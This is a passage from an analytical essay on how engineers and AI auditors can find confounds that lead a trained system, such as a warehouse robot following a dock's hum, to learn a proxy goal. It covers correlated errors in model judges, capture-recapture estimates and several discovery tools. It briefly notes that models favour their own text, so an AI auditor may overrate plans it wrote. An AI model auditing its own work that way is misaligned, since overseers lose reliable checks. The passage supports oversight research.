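The tool lets the models describe the system freely, but ordinary code then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't silently skip one. A team could do the same for the warehouse by pairing every sensor on the robot with every object near the dock. The code would then produce "microphone and motor" automatically, and the model would only have to judge whether that pair matters. This works only if the microphone and the motor are both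 on the lists, but the team can build those from the robot's parts list and the building's equipment records instead of relying on anyone to think of every item.

### Agreement between judges

Once somebody has named a factor, a team can use models to judge whether it is dangerous, and may treat agreement between two models as confirmation. This use of agreement is older than language models. Knight and Leveson describe proposals to test critical software by running two versions and assuming the output was right whenever the two agreed.

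Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often such agreement is wrong. They had 15 open models judge whether claims from five datasets were true. If two judges accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

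This is the Littlewood–Miller formula with the covariance written as a correlation. The researchers call the result false agreement.

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and reducing each judge's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. More accurate judges can therefore help more than more independent ones.

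Experiments support this. Gorbett and colleagues read some of the verdicts with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation also fell, but false agreement was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team would learn far more by testing its own pair than by checking which companies made the models.

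Contradictions can prove that some of the judges' agreement is wrong, even when the right answers are unknown. The researchers paired each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, and asked the judges about each separately. If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, when the judges answered in text, the answers that a typical pair of judges agreed on were false 8–37% of the time. Contradictions alone proved a rate of at least 2–11%.

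The check can't detect judges who are consistently wrong together. If two models both accept "the hum could mislead the robot" and "the hum could not mislead the robot", the contradiction exposes a problem. But if both accept only the second claim, the check can't show whether they are both right or both wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues point out that shared errors may be more common in real audits than in their study, because their judges assessed fixed claims rather than each other's work. They cite earlier research showing that models prefer their own text. An auditor might therefore overrate a training plan that it or a closely related model wrote. To decide how much to trust an audit, readers need to know which models wrote the scenarios and judged the results, and whether any of them also advised on the training.

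### Evidence that the designer did not have

The best reply to this concern is that an auditor who shares the designer's prior doesn't have to rely on it. The designer chooses what to vary before training, but the auditor can watch the trained robot, search the training data and examine the network's internal activity. Two people with the same habits of thought can reach different verdicts if one of them has seen the robot drive towards the wrong motor.

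A small extension of the model shows how much this could help. Suppose the auditor has the same prior as the designer, but evidence reveals a share $r$ of the factors it would otherwise miss. Its chance of missing factor $x$ becomes $(1-r)\theta(x)$. With $r=0.5$, it misses 41% of the designer's omissions instead of 82%, while an auditor with an independent prior and no evidence misses 50%. In this example, evidence helps more than independence if it reveals more than about 39% of what the auditor would have missed.

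This optimistically assumes that the evidence works equally well for every factor. If it reveals 80% of the easy factors but only 10% of the hard ones, the auditor still misses 73% of the designer's omissions. The uneven case is probably more realistic, because factors that nobody thinks of often go unrecorded.

The results with probes partly support the reply. Reading the judges' internal activity instead of their text answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all the gain came from better accuracy, and the errors were no less correlated. So better evidence can reduce shared mistakes without making the judges more independent. But the researchers had trained the probes on labelled examples, which the text answers didn't benefit from. The probes also read each judge's own activity, whereas an auditor would examine a different system, the robot.

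Behaviour can show whether a system learned the goal or a proxy only if the two differ in some of the observed cases. If the dock hummed in every one of a thousand videos of successful deliveries, the videos can't distinguish delivering to the dock from following its hum. Training data can be more helpful, because a program can check which recorded signals accompany reward without anyone naming them first. In the warehouse, such a program would flag the hum if the team had kept the sound recordings. It would also flag the dock's marking and perhaps hundreds of harmless signals, and the auditor would have to decide which ones matter. The auditor's prior would still affect that decision, but it is easier to judge a signal that has already been named than to think of it.

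Knight and Leveson's audit did not need a list of likely mistakes. A generator varied all the inputs at random and the reference program supplied the right answers, so the tests could show that students had mishandled points on a line even if nobody had suspected it. The million tests exposed 45 faults that the students' own checks and the 200 acceptance tests had missed. But the generator could vary only the inputs in the specification. Similarly, if the hum in a warehouse simulator always comes from the dock, even a million tests would not separate the hum from the dock.

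## How can factors that neither people nor models named be found?

Engineers can't list the factors that they and their model both overlooked, but they can estimate how many there are. They can also look for candidates in sources that don't depend on recall, such as the training data or the trained system's mistakes.

### Estimating the gap from two lists

Biologists can count the fish in a lake without draining it. They catch some, mark them, put them back and cast the net again later. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the lake. This method, called capture–recapture, works the same way for lists. If the engineers name $n_1$ factors, the model names $n_2$ and they share $m$, the estimated total is

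$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}.$$

Two lists of 20 factors that share 16 give an estimated total of $20\times20/16=25$. The lists contain 24 different factors, so only one seems to be missing. This seems to improve on the Good–Turing estimate, which covers only the factors a single proposer would eventually list.

The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, but Eckhardt and Lee's argument about shared omissions applies to shared entries too. If both proposers name factor $i$ with the same chance $p_i$, which averages $\bar p$ over $N$ factors, each list contains about $N\bar p$ of them and the two lists share about $N(\bar p^2+\operatorname{Var}(p))$. The estimate is then

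$$\hat N\approx N\,\frac{\bar p^2}{\bar p^2+\operatorname{Var}(p)}.$$

The estimate is too low whenever some factors are easier to think of than others. The designer and auditor who shared a prior left 41% of the factors off both lists. If 40 factors matter, each list has 20 entries on average, and the two lists share 16.4. Almost exactly these numbers gave the earlier estimate of one missing factor, but here an average of 16.4 factors are on neither list.

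Factors that neither people nor models could name don't affect the estimate. If the images had 100 more faint patterns that people can't see and models have never read about, both lists would stay the same, and so would the estimate.

The estimate can also be too high. If the model sees the engineers' list and avoids repeating it, $m$ shrinks and the estimate rises sharply, so the two proposers should work separately. Short lists also make the estimate erratic. In the imaginary warehouse C, two lists of six factors had two in common, which gives an estimate of 18 when the true number was 40. With one shared factor, the estimate would have been 36. But because people and models tend to forget the same things, the estimate is usually too low. A high estimate from two long, separate lists is therefore a good reason to suspect that many factors are missing, while a low estimate is very weak evidence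 that few are.

### Letting the training examples suggest patterns

A model that reads the training data doesn't have to rely only on what it remembers about similar tasks. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built a system on this idea for text classifiers. They tried it mainly on two datasets. In MNLI, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In CivilComments, it decides whether an online comment is toxic. The system works in five steps:

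1. *Proposing.* A language model reads small batches of examples without their labels and describes surface patterns in them. For each pattern it also writes a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One such line checks whether the second sentence contains a word like "never" or "not".
2. *Cleaning.* The system runs the code, has models repair faulty lines, and merges patterns that are nearly the same.
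3. *Filtering.* Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking. The ten best continue.
4. *Screening.* The system looks at examples that contain a pattern but don't have its usual label. A classifier that relies on the pattern should wrongly predict that label more often there.
5. *Editing.* GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label reliably drops, the system concludes that the classifier was using the pattern.

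On MNLI, 625 proposals shrank to 172 after cleaning and then to ten. The editing step confirmed nine of these for BERT, an older language model that the researchers had trained on the task, and six for its successor RoBERTa. The pattern most strongly tied to a label ("always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second) was not confirmed for either model. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong link in the data doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses it. That is true in general, but this example is doubtful because removing the pattern lowered the classifier's confidence by 7.4 percentage points, about as much as removing negation words, which were confirmed with a drop of 7.9 points. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm the effect.

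CivilComments gives a better idea of what each step adds. The researchers sorted comments into 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities (such as Muslim or female) and the two labels, and measured accuracy in the group where the classifier did worst. They used the same debiasing method throughout, retraining the classifier's last layer on balanced data, and changed only the source of the patterns used for balancing.

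| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% |
| Single-word statistics | 64.8% |
| Model proposals, unfiltered | 65.1% |
| Single-word statistics, filtered | 68.2% |
| UNMASK, all ten patterns after filtering | 70.7% |
| UNMASK, the nine that also passed a stricter editing test | 71.8% |

An earlier study that balanced the data with hand-labelled identities reached 70.1%, so the automatic patterns were about as useful as human labels. Most of the gain over the raw proposals came from filtering them. The stricter editing test added only 1.2 points, less than the variation between training runs. The ranking also depends on the debiasing method, since single-word statistics reached 69.3% and UNMASK only 66.0% with a different one.

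The ten best single words were all insults and revealed none of the eight identities. UNMASK's patterns included words for six of them, all but *male* and *female*. Hardly any model asked about bias would omit gender, so the proposer may well have included it among its 1,695 candidates. In that case, a later step dropped it, and better proposals would not have helped.

Some of the patterns that passed aren't clearly confounds. Removing words like "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's confidence that a comment was toxic by 67 points, but insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. Similarly, Ravuru and Srivastava say that words like "excellent" go with positive labels in film reviews because they are what the task measures. Somebody still has to decide whether a classifier should rely on a pattern, because the system can only test whether it does.

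The code also limits which patterns the system can consider. A line of code can count words or check for a list of names, but it can't easily recognise a topic or a writing style. In one part of a third dataset, none of 95 proposals passed the filter. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that there may have been no surface pattern to find, or that there may have been one their code couldn't express.

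### Telling recall from discovery

UNMASK's main successes on MNLI are confounds that were already well known. Researchers reported in 2018 that negation words go with contradictions in such data, and described the effect of overlapping words a year later. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which confounds each one uses. Testing on known confounds was a sensible way to check the filters, but it is weak evidence that the system can find new ones. The proposing model was probably trained on those papers, and could recognise the kind of data from a few sentence pairs even without labels. Confounds it recalls are still real, but recall may not help with the next dataset if nobody has written about it.

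*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) is unusually careful to distinguish recovering a known factor from discovering a new one. The experiment deliberately strengthened a documented confound in the training pictures, jets of water that help a classifier tell lifeboats from crocodiles. The paper says that recovering this confound "checks the ranking, it is not a discovery".

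To tell the two apart, researchers could plant a confound that no paper describes. For example, they could edit MNLI so that the second sentence names a river whenever it contradicts the first. They would then run the proposer on the edited data and on the original. Let $h_1$ be the share of runs that name the planted factor when it is there, and $h_0$ the share that name it when it isn't. The data's contribution is

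$$h_1-h_0.$$

If a model suggests negation words in 90% of runs on ordinary MNLI and in 85% of runs on a version where negation is equally common under every label, it is mostly recalling the factor rather than finding it in the data. A model has discovered a factor from the data if, for example, it mentions rivers in 60% of runs with a planted link between rivers and contradictions, but in only 1% without it. Because UNMASK hides the labels from its proposer, the proposer could notice that rivers come up surprisingly often, but not that they come up in contradictions. The filter would have to detect that link, and it can only test factors the proposer has written down.

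### Starting from captions, mistakes and attributes

Three systems for images look for candidate factors in different places. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses captions to study models that rank pictures by how well they fit a search term. One model captions every picture, and another extracts objects and descriptions of at most two words from the captions. The system then checks which of these are more or less common among the top-ranked pictures than in the whole collection. Given the search term "good" and a collection of faces, for example, one ranking model favoured smiling faces.

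The captioning model has its own blind spots, and Parent and colleagues prove that a certain amount of bias in it does no harm. Suppose it mentions a feature in a share $\alpha$ of the pictures that have it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't. If $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ is the real difference in how common the feature is, the expected measured difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{obs}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

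The direction is right as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. But if the captioning model never mentions a feature, both are zero and so is the measured difference, however strongly the ranking depends on that feature. A caption of the warehouse would mention the striped marking on the dock, but probably not the compression pattern around it.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, start from mistakes. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and got 11,225 wrong. The researchers then narrowed these down:

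| Stage | Errors left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's wrong answers | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o blames a misleading cue and names it | 1,717 |
| People agree, sometimes after correcting the cue | 194 |
| The cue also misleads a model in newly generated pictures | 124 |

One of the cues was a pair of ski poles, which made a walking person seem to be skiing. Errors are a good place to look for such factors because they come from the system's behaviour, not from anyone's idea of what might go wrong. But GPT-4o both made the errors and explained them. People checked only the 1,717 errors it attributed to a cue, so any cue it missed in the other 9,508 went unnoticed. They also rejected 89% of the explanations they checked, which suggests that GPT-4o was poor at explaining its own errors. People or another model could explain a random sample of the remaining errors, which would take little work and help estimate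 what the procedure missed.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) looks for combinations of attributes, such as an object's colour or the clutter behind it, on which a trained model does badly. After interviewing engineers and analysing common errors, Chen, Zhao and Xu sorted attributes into those of the main object, the background and the picture as a whole. GPT proposes attributes of each kind, partly by comparing pairs of pictures from the dataset, and then labels every picture. A program then searches for the combinations.

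BLIP, a model that connects pictures with text, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when something man-made was in view, such as the iron fence of a zoo. The attribute that exposed this error, whether the picture contains a man-made object, had looked irrelevant. When three models listed misleading cues for howler monkeys, none named a fence or anything else made by people. Asking about a broad class revealed the kind of cue that those lists of specific objects had left out. The same approach might work in the warehouse, where "anything that makes a sound" is easier to think of than the hum of one motor.

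Many of the problems HiBug2 reports are probably flukes, though. It flags a combination of attributes if accuracy on the matching pictures is more than 20 points below the model's average, even when only ten pictures match. A classifier that is right 78% of the time will get five or fewer out of ten right about 5% of the time by luck. With thousands of possible combinations, luck could explain a good part of the 1,086 problems found in one classifier. They can't all be flukes, because adding 500 training pictures chosen from the worst combinations raised that classifier's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 random pictures raised it to 81.7%.

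All four systems find things that nobody had listed in advance, but each has its own limits on what it can name:

| System | Where candidates come from | What it cannot name |
|---|---|---|
| UNMASK | Patterns a model notices in unlabelled text | Anything a line of code can't test, such as topic or style |
| SPELUNKA | Captions of the pictures | Anything the captions leave out or that takes more than two words |
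| SpuriVerse | Questions GPT-4o got wrong | Cues that caused no errors, or that GPT-4o failed to blame |
| HiBug2 | Attributes of the object, background and whole picture | Attributes that GPT doesn't propose or can't label |

A team could combine these methods, because their limits differ. But the three image systems all depend on a model to describe the picture in words, so they would probably all miss a confound that has no name.

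### Searching for failures without naming a cause

Some methods don't need a name for the factor. The search that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used against proxy goals looks for levels where an agent falls far short of what was possible. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\ell$, this shortfall is called regret:

$$G(\pi;\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\ell)-V(\pi;\ell),$$

where $V$ is the expected reward. Measuring the worst regret instead of the average reward makes rare levels count. Suppose that the hum comes from somewhere other than the dock in 1% of levels, and that rewards run from 0 to 1. A robot that follows the hum loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score may never correct it. The regret in one of those rare levels can be close to 1, and an adversary looking for high regret will keep returning to them. Nobody has to suspect the hum.

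The adversary still needs to be able to move the hum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a version that makes random changes to existing levels. When those changes could separate the true goal from its proxy, the method prevented proxy goals even though the original generator never produced a level that separated them. When the changes couldn't, the adversary depended on the generator to supply such a level. The designer therefore has to list everything in the simulator that can be moved or changed, but doesn't have to guess which of those things might mislead the robot. The hum can only be on that list if the simulator includes sound.

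Regret is also hard to measure because the best possible score is usually unknown. The researchers estimated it from the best score the agent had ever achieved in a level. In a game with keys and treasure chests, the agent rarely did well by chance in the levels that mattered, so its regret there looked small. One version of the adversary overlooked those levels and did worse than random sampling. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe another problem. Some regret is unavoidable, for instance if two docks look identical and the robot has to guess. Once this unavoidable regret is the worst left, the adversary presents only such levels, and the robot stops improving elsewhere. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, keeps learning on the other levels, but it too works only with the levels its designers made possible.

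Another approach is to train several predictors that all fit the training data but disagree elsewhere. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are two predictors, training minimises

$$L(f_1)+L(f_2)+\lambda\,A(f_1,f_2),$$

where $L$ is the error on labelled examples, $A$ measures how often the two agree on unlabelled examples, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages agreement. In the warehouse, one predictor might locate the dock by its marking and the other by its hum. In a recording with a similar motor across the building, they would point to different places. An engineer could then listen to the recording, say where the dock really is, and discard the predictor that was wrong. It is much easier to answer "where is the dock?" than "what have we forgotten?"

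This works only if the unlabelled data contains cases where one cue appears without the other. If every recording has the hum at the dock, the two predictors will agree, or the pressure to disagree will push one of them towards some meaningless quirk. Two predictors can also represent only two explanations, while dozens may fit the training data. More predictors help, but they produce more disagreements for someone to settle. If the team kept the video and threw away the sound, no number of predictors will reveal the hum.

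A team could also train a system to resist misleading cues in general. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some of SpuriVerse's 124 cues, and its accuracy on cues left out of the training rose from 35% to 78%. This is encouraging for factors that nobody has named, but part of the improvement may have come from learning to avoid tempting answers, which were wrong in every training question with a misleading cue. A 14% drop in overall performance fits that explanation. The cues left out of the training were also selected in the same way as the rest, so GPT-4o or a person had been able to name each of them.

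### Planting confounds to measure coverage

In real training environments, nobody knows how many factors are on neither list. Researchers can get around this by planting the confounds themselves. For the warehouse, such a test could work like this:

1. *Build a pool.* People who won't take part in the listing assemble hundreds of factors from mechanical sources, such as the simulator's variables, the robot's sensors and the building's equipment records. If they simply brainstormed, the pool would contain their own blind spots.
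2. *Plant one at random.* They tie that factor to the dock during training and vary the others.
3. *Check that it matters.* They train a robot, separate the factor from the dock and see whether the robot follows it. If not, they leave it out of the count.
4. *Collect lists.* Engineers and models each receive the same description of the task and list what to vary, without seeing the pool or each other's answers.
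5. *Score the lists.* Judges who don't know which lists came from models mark whether each one contains the planted factor.

After many repetitions, the researchers could fill in all four cells of the table, including the share of factors that both lists miss. If engineers and model together missed none of 30 planted factors, the true share missed by both could still be as high as about 10%, so a useful test would need to be fairly large. Some runs should have no planted factor, to measure false alarms. If the proposers also see training data, these runs provide the $h_0$ needed to separate discovery from recall.

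Nobody seems to have done this for training environments, but parts of the test exist elsewhere. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) examines how the traits of invented personas combine to change a language model's answers. Its benchmark starts from real answers, removes the combined effects and adds known ones to some versions. Because the rest of the structure stays realistic, the researchers can measure how many effects a method finds and how often it raises a false alarm. However, the benchmark tests statistical methods, not lists written from memory.

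Parent and colleagues ran one small test of SPELUNKA. They turned half of a collection of television pictures grey and searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was grey, and the system correctly identified "black-and-white" as the most biased feature. But the test covered only one factor, which almost any caption would mention.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, come closer to measuring coverage. A language model reads 30 job, loan or university applications and proposes features that could sway another model's decision. The system then adds and removes each feature and looks for changes in decisions that the other model doesn't explain. It found effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing that earlier manual work on these biases had not covered. In a test with secretly planted biases, it detected 85% of them, but this is weak evidence about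 blind spots unless the planted biases included some that a model would be unlikely to think of. For the real decisions, the published tables give the same label to features that had no significant effect and features that the first model never proposed in that run. Separating the two would show how much the proposals vary from run to run.

The largest test so far, *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026), simulated 20 populations of 54,000 people, each with its own hidden causes of heart disease. AI agents had to find which of 2,941 proteins caused the disease and which only appeared to. The proteins had labels such as PROT_0412, so the agents couldn't recall anything about them from the literature.

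The agents did badly at explaining misleading proteins. They earned points for rejecting each one and giving the right reason, such as confounding or reverse causation, where the disease changes the protein. The best average among nine agents was 2.87 out of 15, even though the instructions named all five possible reasons. The score is based on the share of misleading proteins found multiplied by the share of rejections that were right, so an agent with 44% on both would score about this much. The agents rarely proposed the confounded proteins as causes, so they weren't necessarily fooled. This was also a choosing task, so the low score doesn't measure coverage, but it suggests that a model given the right list of dangers may still fail to recognise them in data.

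Another result looks more like a shared blind spot. Fifteen of the populations contained a protein whose effect on the disease appeared mainly over five years of follow-up. Only one of 405 attempts by the nine agents named such a protein as a cause. The agents ran 413 simulated experiments, and none tested one of these proteins or the misleading partner that accompanied each. The agents may all have neglected slow effects out of habit, or the signal may have been too weak in the data from the first visit. An error in the simulated follow-up scans could also have made the signal harder to find. Distinguishing these explanations would require another run with the error fixed and, for some agents, a hint that effects can be slow. If the hint alone were enough for agents to find these proteins, they could have found them before but hadn't thought to look.

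A planted test can measure coverage only for the kinds of factor in its pool. Mechanical sources make the pool less dependent on human imagination. Researchers could also add unnamed factors, such as faint computer-generated image patterns, and check whether anyone suggests a broader class that contains them. The pool would still leave out anything that the simulator can't represent and that isn't in the records.
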